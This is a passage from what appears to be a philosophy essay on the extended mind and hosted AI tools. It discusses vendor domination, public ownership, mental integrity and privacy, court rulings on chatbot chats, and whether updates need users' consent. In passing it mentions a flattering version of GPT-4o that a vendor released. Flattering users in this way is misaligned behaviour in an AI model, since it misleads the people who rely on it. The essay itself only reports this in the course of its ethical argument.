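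Tenants also pay rent, which helps landlords buy more property and makes it harder for tenants to buy any. Carter calls this exploitation, because the dependent group's efforts maintain the powerful group's status. Good eviction laws would reduce the domination but not the exploitation. She therefore thinks that renting out homes for profit may be unjust however well a government regulates it, and that only social or non-profit landlords might be acceptable.

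Carter finds the same dependence in software that needs a company's continuing support. In April 2025, LG announced that it would shut down the update service for its mobile phones, presumably for good commercial reasons, since few people still used the phones. Carter argues that the small number of users doesn't reduce what each of them loses, and one could say the same about the 0.1% of ChatGPT users who still chose GPT-4o.

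On a standard view of equality, Carter says, rules that make companies compensate users for lost access might be enough to stop the relationship from being dominating. She doubts they would make it just, because money can make up for a setback to a particular project, but these tools are tied to who their users are. She suggests that hosted software may be incompatible with a society of equals, or that perhaps the public should own the servers, so that democratic control balances the companies' power.

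In one way, Carter's argument applies more strongly to vendors than to landlords. A landlord who entered a tenant's home without permission and rearranged the kitchen would be breaking the law in most places, while vendors routinely change the tools their customers use. But the part about exploitation fits vendors poorly. Rent can keep tenants from ever owning a home, whereas a $20 monthly subscription doesn't keep Marta from downloading an open-weight model. Without that part, the argument is mainly about domination, which enforceable rules can reduce.

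Carter is right that compensation has limits. If the sesame note disappeared, a refund would not help Mr Linden, but a copy of the note would, and Marta could have a right to a copy without public ownership. People who miss a particular model are a harder case, because neither money nor a copy of their chats would bring it back. A public operator could keep every old model running for them, but it would face the same costs that OpenAI cited, and taxpayers might be no more willing than shareholders to keep paying them.

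### Should the public own thinking tools?

Stronge, who runs the Autonomy Institute, makes a bolder case for public ownership. If a phone or an assistant is part of its user's mind, the user pays monthly rent for part of their own mind, and companies place advertisements in it. He thinks people should have a say in how such tools work. Many cities own their water, electricity or transport because residents won't accept a private monopoly over basic needs, and he argues that tools for remembering, using language and making decisions should be publicly owned too.

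Stronge's proposals include publicly funded development, cooperative ownership and a public AI agency modelled on a health service. He wants democratic oversight of both the tools' design and the data they collect, with limits on advertising and on features that capture attention. He also wants access to be a social right, because society could otherwise divide into people with powerful aids to thinking and people without them.

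The argument about access is the most persuasive part, and someone who rejects the extended mind can accept it. But it isn't really an argument for ownership. Governments buy textbooks from private publishers and give them to schoolchildren, and they could buy AI subscriptions too.

State ownership raises the worry that the state would dominate people as well. Roman republicans called domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A city that owns the waterworks learns how much water a household uses, but a state that ran Marta's assistant could learn what she was planning and whom she was angry with, and it has police who could act on that information. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that a face-recognition app may be very useful to someone in the European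 Union who can't recognise faces unaided, but very dangerous to a person living under an authoritarian government.

Carter's answer is democratic control. This would give Marta one vote among millions, which would offer little protection if the majority wanted to read caterers' notes. She can also leave OpenAI more easily than she can leave her country. Stronge wants thinking tools to be free from political as well as commercial interference, but someone has to enforce that, presumably courts and independent auditors. A public operator that answered to them would dominate Marta about as little as the bound vendor does. So if the aim is non-domination, who owns the servers matters less than whether someone outside can enforce limits on the owner.

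Public ownership might still be worthwhile for other reasons, since a public operator has no shareholders asking for more advertising and is less likely to go bankrupt. Stronge suggests that governments should promote agents that run on people's own machines. This would protect people from domination better than public ownership would, because neither a company nor a ministry would control the tool remotely.

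### Books, doctors and roads

David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers who proposed the extended mind, thinks people worry too much about dependence. In a passage from his book *Reality+*, quoted by Stronge, he grants that people would be at a loss if someone took away their books, computers, cars and furnaces, but replies that these things have mostly made people better off. Needing heating to get through the winter doesn't seem to make a person less autonomous.

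This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that dependence by itself reduces autonomy, but Christman's test doesn't imply that, since most people don't want to repudiate their reliance on roads. Relational accounts don't imply it either, because the philosophers who developed them were rejecting self-sufficiency as an ideal. The reply also doesn't answer McLeod's point about misplaced confidence, which concerns misjudging one's abilities rather than needing help.

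Stronge objects that a search engine is unlike books or heating because a private company profits from its use, and he compares Google to a private gas supplier. But profit doesn't quite distinguish them, since companies also make money from books and furnaces. The more important difference is that a search company keeps control of its product and can change it while people rely on it, whereas a publisher can't change a copy of a book it has already sold.

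Doctors are a closer comparison. A doctor has power over patients, knows things they can't check, and could steer them towards a drug company's products. Partly for that reason, many countries license doctors, restrict what drug companies may pay them, and let patients see their records. These rules put doctors in much the same position as the bound vendor, so people can depend on their doctor without being at the doctor's mercy. Similarly, a council can't lawfully close a public road because it dislikes Marta. So this reply fails against non-domination, and its own examples suggest that the kindly vendor case lacks binding limits on the vendor's power.

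### Tools that make people more autonomous

Some tools help people govern themselves. Clowes and colleagues discuss devices such as the Fitbit, which record people's sleep, movement and habits. Users set goals, watch their progress and change what they do. The philosopher Michael Bratman associates human agency with planning, reflection and self-regulation, and these users do all three with a device's help.

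Telakivi and colleagues describe imaginary devices for people whose conditions make it hard to act as they would like. Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, sometimes bullies his teammates during anxiety attacks, although he tries hard not to. A smartwatch detects the physical signs of an attack and reminds him how to calm down. Riku, who is autistic, often can't tell when he has upset someone, but wants to be able to. A helmet that reads faces and tones of voice lets him take other people's feelings into account. In 2010, researchers designed a real device similar to Ilari's smartwatch. It was a wristband, connected to a heart-rate belt, that could detect when a child was about to have an outburst and suggest calming routines.

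Telakivi and colleagues also describe devices that do harm. In their example, Reko gets an AI assistant to help with his crowded schedule. It plans his days and drafts his messages, and after a while he feels that he no longer makes his own decisions. Clowes and colleagues give a similar example of someone who decides to diet, but whose assistant, trained on their old habits, keeps showing them tempting takeaway offers. The company need not have intended either result, so a tool can undermine autonomy even when its vendor is honest and well regulated. Reko could stop using his assistant, but habit and fading skills may make that difficult.

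Ilari is clearly more autonomous with the watch by Christman's test, because he already wanted to treat his teammates well and now he can. Relational accounts support the same conclusion, since the watch gives him justified self-confidence. The reply therefore refutes any general claim that relying on technology makes people less autonomous, but it can't show that a particular assistant is more like Ilari's watch than like Reko's scheduler.

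It doesn't answer the objection from non-domination, because a person can become more capable and also more exposed to someone else's power. If the manufacturer can change the watch whenever it likes, Ilari's good behaviour depends partly on the manufacturer's good will, and this matters more the more the watch does for him. It would be better to limit what the manufacturer may do to the watch than to take it away from him, which would be perverse.

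### Is possible interference everywhere?

Critics of non-domination say it is impossible to achieve. Marta's neighbours could band together and wreck her kitchen, and her fishmonger could sell her something rotten. If the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would ever have been free. Laws wouldn't solve this, since the government that enforces them could interfere too.

Pettit's account can handle the case of the neighbours. They would go to prison for interfering, so they can't do it at will, and Marta has no good reason to fear or defer to them. The kindly vendor would face no comparable punishment. But the critics are right that nobody can remove every possibility of interference, so domination has to be a matter of degree. How bad it is depends on how easily the vendor could interfere, whether anyone would notice, and how much the choice matters. The kindly vendor's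 power over a fish course is therefore a minor complaint, though it would be serious if the vendor had the same power over an agent that handles most of someone's correspondence.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that Pettit identifies the wrong evil. He argues that people mainly object to subordination, which is having a lower place than another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit describes the view, subordination exists only if the people involved recognise the difference in power, and the stronger party can presumably end it by neither using nor endorsing that power. It also holds only between individual human beings, because Kolodny considers it a category mistake to rank a person below an organisation. On this view, a kindly vendor can't subordinate Marta.

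Kolodny's view probably fits Marta's feelings better. She doesn't feel inferior to OpenAI, and Pettit's test of looking others in the eye is hard to apply to a company. Her complaint about the steering vendor wasn't about rank either, since she would mind her assistant working for a fish wholesaler even if she considered herself the equal of everyone employed there.

Even someone who cares only about actual interference has a reason to prefer the bound vendor, because its auditors can tell Marta whether anyone is interfering. Suppose the kindly vendor never will interfere, and Marta gets the same menus from it for life as she would have got from the bound vendor. Some people will say she has lost nothing, and Pettit's definitions are unlikely to change their minds. But Marta can't know she is in this position. The steering vendor's menus look just as reasonable as the kindly vendor's, she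 has never met the managers, and new managers may replace them next year.

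## Is interfering with the tool a wrong against the person?

Marta objected to a power that the kindly vendor never used. Suppose someone does use such a power, by deleting the sesame note or reading her chats. That person may have broken a contract or a data protection law, but may also have done something to Marta herself. Clark and Chalmers hint at this near the end of *The Extended Mind*, where they write that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes have "the same moral significance as interfering with their person".

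Clark and Chalmers didn't develop the remark, but other philosophers have. They argue that damaging a device can be assault, that tearing up a note can violate a right that protects the mind, and that nobody except the user should see certain data. These arguments assume that tools can be part of a mind, so anyone who rejects that assumption will want to know which of the conclusions still hold without it.

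### Assault on a laptop

The argument about assault comes from Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016). This is J. Adam Carter, who proposed the test for planting and erasing beliefs, and Orestis Palermos, who defends the feedback loop as the mark of an extended mind. They reason as follows:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties is personal assault.
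2. An outside device can be such a part, if it is well enough integrated with the person's thinking.
3. So intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly personal assault.

Carter and Palermos treat the first premise as a definition, which they take from a British ruling that a bodily injury can include injury to the parts of the victim's body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They read the ruling as concerned with what a part does, not what it is made of. But the ruling mentions parts of the victim's body, whereas the premise mentions parts of a person, and much of the argument depends on that change. A judge could accept the whole ruling and still point out that ChatGPT isn't part of Marta's body. Carter and Palermos expect the objection that such definitions were meant to cover only the biological body, because the people who wrote them couldn't imagine a person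 consisting of anything else. They answer that this objection could be mistaken, since theories that define the mind by what it does have been gaining ground, and personal devices have begun to blur the line between people's biological and digital lives.

The second premise is extended cognition, which counts a tool as integrated with its user if there is a feedback loop between them. A shopping list and a phone number stored on a SIM card fail this test because information only flows one way. A laptop passes when someone uses it to draft and redraft an essay. The sesame note also does badly on this test, so deleting it probably wouldn't be assault even if it put Mr Linden in hospital, but sabotaging the assistant halfway through a long planning session might be.

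Carter and Palermos compare two people whose laptops a hacker has ruined. One laptop is brand new. The owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he thinks. On their argument, only the second owner is a victim of assault. Most people would feel sorrier for him, but they might think he had simply lost more, like someone whose heavily annotated book burns along with a neighbour's new copy.

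Carter and Palermos's other example, Neil Harbisson, is harder to dismiss. Harbisson, an artist who was born unable to see colours, wears a device fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. At a demonstration in 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off his head. Carter and Palermos ask what we should say if the officers had left his body unharmed but scrambled the device so that every colour sounded wrong. They think calling this property damage would be prejudice in favour of biology. I think most people would agree with them about Harbisson, but pulling at something fixed to a man's skull is already force against his body, so we can't learn much from the example about a hacker who never goes near his victim.

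One objection is that people can replace a laptop but not an arm. Carter and Palermos reply that if artificial limbs ever become as good as natural ones, then by this reasoning, cutting off someone's arm would become property damage. They accept that backups make losing hardware less serious for now. But backups put the settings and records that made the laptop personal in an online account, so they think attacks on the account become the main worry. This applies well to hosted AI systems, since Marta's phone holds hardly anything worth attacking.

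The reply shows that an injury can be assault even if the victim recovers fully, but not that corrupting an account is an injury of that kind. People fear assault partly because it involves pain and someone else's force against their body, and a hacker inflicts neither on Marta. Spiking her drink would be a closer comparison, because it impairs her thinking without violence.

The argument also covers very little of what vendors do, because it requires an intention to harm. OpenAI didn't intend to harm anyone with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Luka knew it was taking something from Replika's users, but it was trying to satisfy a regulator. Carter and Palermos conclude only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

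### Mental integrity

Some philosophers and lawyers would describe spiking a drink as a violation of mental integrity, a person's claim that others not alter their mind without consent. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". Neither the Charter nor the other treaties that mention such a right define mental integrity. Interest in the idea has grown mainly because of brain implants and other devices that act directly on the brain.

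In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) ask what would follow for the right to mental integrity if the extended mind thesis were true, without arguing that it is. They start from a claim they think should be uncontroversial, that a person infringes this right by intentionally altering someone's mental states through physical changes to whatever those states consist of. If mental states are only in the brain, that means altering the brain. But if an entry in Otto's notebook is part of a belief, then someone who tears out the page just before he leaves for the museum infringes his right, just as they would infringe Inga's by tampering with the circuits that hold her memory.

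This widens the right in two ways. Brain implants are no longer a uniquely serious threat to it, because someone with scissors or a stolen password can alter a mind too. The right may also protect implants. If the mind is only in the brain, removing the seizure-warning device from the woman in Australia ended an interference with her mind, although her distress afterwards might still count as a violation. If the device had become part of her mind, removing it was an interference, and would have been one even without her distress.

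Tesink and colleagues apply this reasoning to prison. Prisoners lose their phones and familiar surroundings, so on this view they may lose a considerable part of their minds. Prison could then be as problematic for mental integrity as altering an offender's brain, depending on how much each affects the person. An invigilator who takes a phone from Marta's trainee before an exam would presumably interfere with her mind too. Such interference may be brief, justified and part of rules she agreed to. If it happens every day in schools, then saying that OpenAI has interfered with someone's mind is a weak accusation until we know how serious the interference was.

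Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, proposes a narrower version of the right. An influence violates it only if it is significant, bypasses the person's reasoning, happens without their informed consent, and causes mental harm. The harm can be suffering or the loss of some mental ability. Cassinadri also gives the organism stronger protection than the device, to cover cases in which the device manipulates its user.

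| What happens | Bypasses reasoning? | Without consent? | Mental harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software deletes the sesame note by a rule Marta never saw | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the note was part of her memory |
| An update adds correct public holidays to Otto's calendar | Yes | Yes | No |
| An invigilator takes the trainee's phone | Yes | No, if she agreed to the rules | Possibly, for three hours |
| A hacker copies Marta's notes and changes nothing | No | Yes | Not from the copying itself |

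Only the deleted note meets all three conditions. The added holidays, which J. Adam Carter counted as manipulation, may still infringe what Cassinadri calls cognitive liberty, a person's control over their own mental states. The copied notes concern mental privacy, which Cassinadri treats separately. A hacker could harm someone by overstimulating their brain implant without learning anything about them, and another could steal brain data from a server without doing any mental harm.

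### What if only conscious thought matters?

Buller (2025) argues in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis* that the extended mind would add much less to the threat than people fear, because mental integrity mostly concerns conscious processes that belong to the person as a whole, such as deliberating. According to the most influential account of the extended mind, the extended part is unconscious, like Otto's belief about the address while he is thinking about something else. So an intruder who reaches the extended part still hasn't reached the conscious processes that matter most to mental integrity.

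Clark and Chalmers confine their argument about Otto to stored beliefs, so the second half of this seems right. The first half is harder to accept. Suppose someone erased Inga's memory of her wedding while she was in dreamless sleep. This would alter nothing conscious, but few people would call the threat to her integrity modest. Buller could answer that the harm comes later, when she tries to remember and can't. That is true, but Otto is also harmed later, when he opens his notebook and finds the page gone.

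Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts much of the argument about Otto, including the claim that his notebook does the same job as stored memory, but she finds the conclusion worrying. She therefore rejects an assumption that hardly anyone had questioned, that stored beliefs are mental states. On her view, the mind consists only of the thoughts and experiences a person is currently having, so neither the address in Otto's notebook nor the one in Inga's memory is part of a mind.

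If Gertler is right, whoever erased the memory of the wedding didn't alter Inga's mind that night. Erasing it would still be terrible, because Inga needs her memories to live her life and nobody asked her. This suggests that an act can be as wrong as altering someone's mind without altering it, which leaves less need for a special right to mental integrity. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* considers replacing mental integrity with autonomy, which philosophers understand much better, but worries that this would make it harder to pick out one particular way of losing autonomy. Aas reports in *In defence of mental integrity* that Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel also object that the right would demand too much, since people have no general duty not to influence one another's minds. Cassinadri's conditions partly meet this objection, because ordinary persuasion doesn't bypass anyone's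 reasoning.

### Should only the user be able to read it?

Someone could read Marta's chats without changing anything, but Palermos argues that this could still be a new kind of intrusion. In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), he points out that nobody has ever been able to inspect the detailed contents of another person's brain, so people have always had almost complete mental privacy and may not cope well without it. If phones and laptops hold part of the mind, he thinks their contents may count as "mental data", which deserve the same protection as the contents of the brain. The law could forbid anyone else to obtain them under any circumstances, or companies could encrypt them so thoroughly that nobody could obtain them, whatever the law demanded.

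Clowes and colleagues call this the For My Eyes Only principle and raise two problems with it. First, people may think with a shared source. In their example, users of an art app rely on DBpedia, a version of Wikipedia that computers can read. Giving each user a private copy would hide nothing, since the same facts are public, and it would make the facts less reliable, because errors in Wikipedia get corrected when many people can see them. Second, a company has to know which data are part of someone's mind before it can avoid looking at them. To find out, it would have to watch how each person used the data, which is the kind of surveillance the principle is meant to prevent.

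A hosted AI system poses a more basic difficulty. OpenAI's computers have to process the sesame note to use it in a menu, so the note can't be completely private to Marta. A rule could still stop employees, advertisers and the police from reading it. Someone who wanted what Palermos describes would do better to run a model at home.

Even supporters of mental privacy may not want it to be absolute. Palermos mentions preventing a terrorist attack as a possible exception. *Equivocation and Impracticality in Spyridon Palermos' "Data, Metadata, Mental Data?"* (2023) argues that mental data should be private only until the police have a warrant. It says that if the government could read minds, many people would accept a lawful search of someone's mind for evidence of child abuse. On this view, a court could still obtain a chat even if it were shown to be part of someone's mind.

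In *Why Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act Needs "Mental Data"*, White and Skorburg (2023) defend the concept for a more modest purpose. They discuss a Canadian bill, which never became law, that would have regulated AI systems according to the harm they could do. They would count a dieting app as high-risk even if it only records when and where people eat, because those records can reveal bingeing and fasting, and the app may become part of how its user decides what to eat. They admit that there is no agreement on where minds stop, but reply that Britain extended its animal welfare law to octopuses and crabs without agreement on what sentience is.

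### What courts have done with phones and chats

The best-known court rulings on digital records were decided on privacy and relevance, not on where the mind ends. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy", and Carter and Palermos see some sympathy for extended cognition in this. But Justice Alito's argument was that a phone can hold far more than anyone ever carried on paper. Police may still search the other things in an arrested person's pockets without a warrant, so Otto's notebook, the standard example of an extended mind, would get less protection than a phone full of holiday photographs.

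In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. That duty ended in September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a more senior judge upheld this order in January 2026. The judges recognised that users had an interest in privacy, but thought that the sampling, the removal of identifying details and the limits on who could see the chats protected it well enough.

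Clowes and colleagues give a reason to doubt that removing names is always enough. They imagine a company that anonymises its users' data, then uses the data to train a system that predicts which voters are easy to influence. The company has used what millions of people think to manipulate some of them, without reading any particular person's mind. So the limits on what the publishers could do with the chats mattered at least as much as the removal of names.

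Two American rulings from February 2026 concerned individual users. In *United States v. Heppner*, a man charged with fraud had used Claude to work through his defence. The judge held that prosecutors could use the resulting documents because Claude isn't a lawyer, the man's lawyers hadn't told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to others. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, another judge refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material about their use of ChatGPT. The plaintiff had been preparing for the case, and the judge reasoned that using a program isn't like disclosing something to another person.

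The rulings don't strictly conflict, because the facts of the cases differed. But the first ruling treats a chat largely as something a person has told a company, while the second treats it as work a person has done with a tool. The second description fits extended cognition better, though someone who holds the embedded view can accept it just as easily, since a draft written on a typewriter is also a person's own work. The first description makes a user's privacy depend on the vendor's terms. If Marta asked ChatGPT how to answer a customer who was threatening to sue her, she probably wouldn't think she was making a statement to OpenAI.

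### Reading a phone and reading a mind

Palermos extends the privacy argument in his 2025 book *Cyborg Rights*. If the idea of mind-reading disturbs us, he argues, access to our digital memories should frighten us even more. In 2023, researchers used brain scans and AI to reconstruct roughly what people were hearing or thinking, but this requires a long session and a cooperative subject, and it doesn't recover thoughts word for word. Someone who gets into a phone, by contrast, can read everything in it.

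Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, replies that going through someone's phone is obviously not as bad as reading their thoughts. People mind when someone goes through their phone, but they would mind a machine that read their thoughts far more. Palermos would say that people's feelings haven't yet adjusted to the facts, but Capriati treats the difference in feeling as evidence against Palermos's premises. The two intrusions plainly aren't equally bad, so if a theory implies that they are, perhaps the phone isn't part of the mind.

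Capriati also suggests that the difference arises because thoughts don't fit perfectly into language. Whatever is on a phone has already become text, pictures or sound, which is why people can copy it to another device. People hope that no machine will ever turn thoughts into words. Usefulness can't explain the difference, because someone lost on a mountain at night might rather forget the way down than lose the phone that recorded it.

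This objection is good, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The extended mind concerns stored beliefs, such as the address of a museum, whereas people who dread mind-reading are probably imagining a stranger following their passing thoughts. Much of the difference in feeling disappears if we instead imagine a machine that could retrieve only the addresses and appointments Inga had memorised. That would be creepy, but it isn't clear that it would be much worse than reading Otto's notebook.

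People also choose what to write down, knowing that others might find it. They don't choose their thoughts in the same way, so reading someone's mind takes away control that reading their phone leaves partly intact. Chats with an AI system are somewhere in between. People type half-formed plans and embarrassing questions into ChatGPT that they wouldn't put in a letter, so Capriati's remark that "we are not what we write" is less reassuring when someone reads a year of your chats than when they read your calendar.

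Even if the feeling is reliable, a defender of the extended mind could keep the theory and drop the assumption that every part of a mind deserves the same protection. Capriati asks whether we would punish tampering with someone's phone in the same way as manipulating them through torture. We surely wouldn't, but we also wouldn't punish every interference with a brain in the same way. Drugging someone so that they forgot one address would be a much smaller crime than torturing them.

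### Levy's two parity principles

The philosopher Neil Levy separated these issues in his 2007 book *Neuroethics*. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) quotes the two versions of his ethical parity principle. Under the strong version, altering the outside props people think with is ethically on a par with altering their brains, other things being equal, because the mind extends into its surroundings. Under the weak version, the two are on a par only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes in the props.

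The strong version depends on the extended mind thesis, while the weak version only compares reasons and leaves open where the mind is. A report by UTCP, a centre for philosophy at the University of Tokyo, gives an example from a seminar on Levy's work. If improving someone's memory medically is wrong because it gives them an unfair advantage, then giving them an electronic organiser is wrong for the same reason. Anyone who allows the organiser but forbids the treatment must find another difference between them. Levy accepts the strong version but bases his discussions on the weak one. At the seminar, Professor Nobuhara wondered whether the distinction mattered much if both versions lead to the same ethical conclusions.

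The weak version works well for Marta. If someone secretly erased her own memory of Mr Linden's allergy, she would object that she hadn't agreed to it, that she had no way of noticing, and that she might now poison a customer. She could make the same objections if someone deleted the note. If erasing her memory required drilling into her skull, she would also object to the pain and the risk of infection, but those objections don't apply to deleting the note.

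Critics of the strong version argue that differences remain between external tools and the brain. Tesink and colleagues report that DeMarco and Ford point to two, that external things are easier to replace and that consciousness is located inside the head. Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs argues in *Against Strong Ethical Parity* that theories which give the surroundings a role in thinking don't support parity, though he allows that another reason might. Philosophical Disquisitions agrees with much of this but doubts that Heinrichs should rely so heavily on replaceability. That doubt seems justified, because being replaceable reduces the harm inside the head as well as outside it. Deleting the sesame note is less serious if there is a copy, and erasing Inga's memories would be less serious if doctors could restore them from a backup.

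### Choosing a theory of mind for its ethics

Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza use ethics to decide between the extended and embedded views. They think the metaphysical dispute has reached a stalemate and that the distinction matters more for ethics. They prefer the extended view because they consider it more progressive and inclusive. For example, it treats someone who thinks with the help of a device as a complete thinker rather than a deficient one with an aid. Guido Cassinadri's reply, *Moral Reasons Not to Posit Extended Cognitive Systems* (2022), criticises four of their arguments, including the claim that the extended view would protect people better.

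Better protection doesn't seem to show that the extended view is true. If Otto's notebook deserves protection, a law could protect it without declaring it part of his mind. Farina and Lavazza could reply that when the evidence is evenly balanced, we may as well use the description with better effects. But describing a tool as part of the user's mind doesn't always benefit the user.

Clowes and colleagues illustrate this with Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system to assess candidates, so closely that it meets the conditions for being part of her mind. The system turns out to discriminate by sex or ethnicity. If it is only a tool, suspicion falls on its developer, whose opaque software influenced her. If it is part of her mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, for which people are normally responsible. The extended view therefore seems to move the blame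 from the developer to the user. Credit would move in the same direction, so praise for a good building would go to Anna, the architect, rather than to the maker of her design program.

Treating an AI system as part of its user's mind might help the vendor avoid responsibility for the system's errors. If ChatGPT were part of Marta's mind, OpenAI's lawyers could blame a menu with sesame in it on her own lapse of memory.

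I don't think the blame shifts that easily. People aren't automatically to blame for everything that happens in their brains, and if a surgeon had secretly made Janet prejudiced, we would blame the surgeon. Telakivi and colleagues explain that responsibility requires the ability to understand moral reasons and control one's behaviour accordingly, and that an honest mistake can be an excuse. They also separate whether a tool is part of someone's thinking from whether it is part of the person as an agent. The second depends partly on whether the person is in control or someone is manipulating them.

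Janet's blame therefore depends mostly on what she knew and could have checked, and she and the developer can both be at fault. She is at fault if the rejected candidates were nearly all women and she never wondered why, even if the system was merely a tool. But if the bias was too subtle for her to detect and the developer hid its test results, the developer is at fault, even if the system was part of her mind.

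### If tools are only supports

Most of the practical conclusions survive if the embedded view is right, although the reasons for them change.

| What someone does | If the tool is part of her mind | If it only supports her thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker deliberately cripples Marta's assistant while she is using it | Assault, on Carter and Palermos's argument | A computer crime, made worse by how much she relied on the assistant |
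| A hidden rule deletes the sesame note | Violates her mental integrity | Wrongs her by secretly removing something she relied on |
| An employee reads her chats out of curiosity | Comparable to reading her mind, for Palermos | A serious breach of privacy, because of what people put in chats |
| Someone alters a note and restores it before she looks | Alters her mind, though it costs her nothing | Wrong only if it breaks a rule, a promise or her privacy |

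The claim that interfering with the device is assault fails because it requires the device to be part of the person. The main argument for keeping chats absolutely secret fails too, but there is still the argument that people may want a place to think which courts can't access. The interest in supportive surroundings that Matilda Carter describes still applies, but the interest she describes in extended mental authenticity applies only to people whose minds really extend into their devices.

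The two views differ most clearly over the note that was altered and restored. According to Tesink and colleagues, removing part of a person's mind infringes their rights whether or not they suffer for it. Someone who thinks tools support the mind but aren't part of it has to object on other grounds. Otto owns his notebook, so he can object to anyone who touches it without asking. Marta owns the words she typed but not the system that stores and uses them. If that system isn't part of her mind, privacy law and the company's obligations to her as a customer determine what OpenAI may do with it when no harm results.

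## Does a vendor owe its dependent users more than a seller owes a customer?

A shop that sells Marta a cookbook owes her little beyond a complete book that matches its description, and it can stop stocking the book the next day. OpenAI keeps control of the product it sells her, and by now she may find it hard to work without it. This seems to give the company further obligations, but it is much less clear what they are and where they come from.

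Vold and Hernández-Orallo take the most demanding view in *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*. They argue that if a tool has become part of someone's mind, its manufacturer needs that person's informed consent before updating it, discontinuing it or looking at their data. On a strict interpretation of the extended mind, they write, changing the tool "should be compared to modifying the brain".

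### The consent rule

Vold and Hernández-Orallo give the example of Helen, who is 80 and has Alzheimer's disease. She wears glasses that label the objects around her, recognise her relatives and warn her of hazards. If the manufacturer replaced the red outline around a hot stove with a symbol she had never seen, she might burn herself before she learned what it meant. It therefore seems reasonable that somebody should ask her first. Vold and Hernández-Orallo also want such tools to meet standards at least as strict as those for drugs.

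The rule is less attractive when users would want the change. In the example of the basketball app, Clowes and colleagues argue that leaving a known bug in place could be as bad as tampering with someone's notes, because people use the app to get correct figures. Asking them first would achieve little, since they have no reason to refuse. A company that waits for consent before fixing a security flaw leaves its users exposed to attackers. Many apps also depend on other online services that keep changing, so an app may stop working if the user refuses an update.

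A defender of the rule could let people consent in advance. Marta could agree once to all corrections of factual errors and all security fixes, much as patients agree before an operation to whatever the surgeon must do to stop the bleeding. The comparison with the brain supports this, because doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without asking. But advance consent is informed only if people know what kind of change they are agreeing to. Consent to "improvements" would be too vague, since OpenAI thought the flattering version of GPT-4o was an improvement. Advance consent works for repairs, but not for changes to a model's manner or judgement, because users disagree about which of those changes are repairs.

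The vendor would also struggle to know whose consent it needs. As with mental privacy, OpenAI would have to watch people closely to learn whose minds extend into ChatGPT. This is a bigger problem for the consent rule, because the rule forbids the company to look at those people's data without asking them. Collecting the information would also be dangerous, because a company could use it to overcharge people who can't do without its product.

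OpenAI could avoid monitoring anyone by treating all its users as extended, but then someone who asks for one cake recipe a year would have the same veto as Marta. It could easily let people declare that they rely on the tool, but those who rely on it most unthinkingly are probably the least likely to say so. The best solution may be to decide by type of product. A company that makes glasses for people with dementia knows, without monitoring Helen, that its customers will come to depend on them. This suggests that the rule suits medical aids much better than general chatbots.

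The most serious difficulty is that nobody else thinks with Helen's brain, whereas millions of people share the weights behind ChatGPT. If the company needed everyone's consent to change them, one refusal would stop the change for all. Suppose a model has a million users, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing. The chance that they all agree is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

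With 100 million users, the chance that every one of them would agree to an update is practically zero. The company could instead keep the old version running for those who refuse. But GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so OpenAI would have had to run six versions by the end of that year. If users could have accepted some updates and refused others, there could have been as many as 32 versions.

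Clowes and colleagues describe a case in which a veto would hurt other vulnerable people. A company tests a memory app on a few people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to rely on it. It then wants to redesign the app for more devices, which could help millions, but it can't afford to maintain the prototype as well. Someone who judges actions by their results might sacrifice the early users' interests, while someone who thinks people have rights against such interference might forbid the change. The consent rule would also forbid it, which is hard to accept because the people waiting for the new app have memory problems too. Still, the early users have a stronger claim than ordinary customers, since the company recruited them. Medical ethics already expects researchers to plan for participants who still need a treatment when a trial ends. The company could owe its early users similar help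 without having to give them a veto.

The rule works much better for stored memory than for weights. Nobody but Marta uses the sesame note, so OpenAI could ask her before deleting it without delaying anything for anyone else. The company wouldn't need to know whether the note was part of her mind, because it could easily ask every user.

### Reliance that the vendor invited

Companies can also acquire obligations by encouraging people to count on them. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that someone who has led another person to expect something, and can see that the other person will lose a lot if it doesn't happen, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. They can do what the other person expected, but a timely warning or compensation may be enough.

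AI vendors invite reliance. ChatGPT collects notes about its users without being asked, and OpenAI sells agents that run people's accounts for them. A vendor can also discourage reliance. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which lists the models it is withdrawing from programmers, advises against building business-critical products on preview models unless the customer can switch at short notice. A programmer who ignores such a clear warning has little reason to complain later. But a similar warning buried in the terms of use would be a poor excuse if everything else about the product encouraged Marta to rely on it.

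None of this is unique to AI. A manufacturer that persuades a restaurant to design its kitchen around a special oven shouldn't stop supplying parts without warning. But the cooks still know how to cook if the oven breaks, while a thinking tool may weaken the skills its users would need without it, or keep them from learning those skills. If Marta's trainee never learned to plan menus alone, for example, she couldn't do it without the tool.

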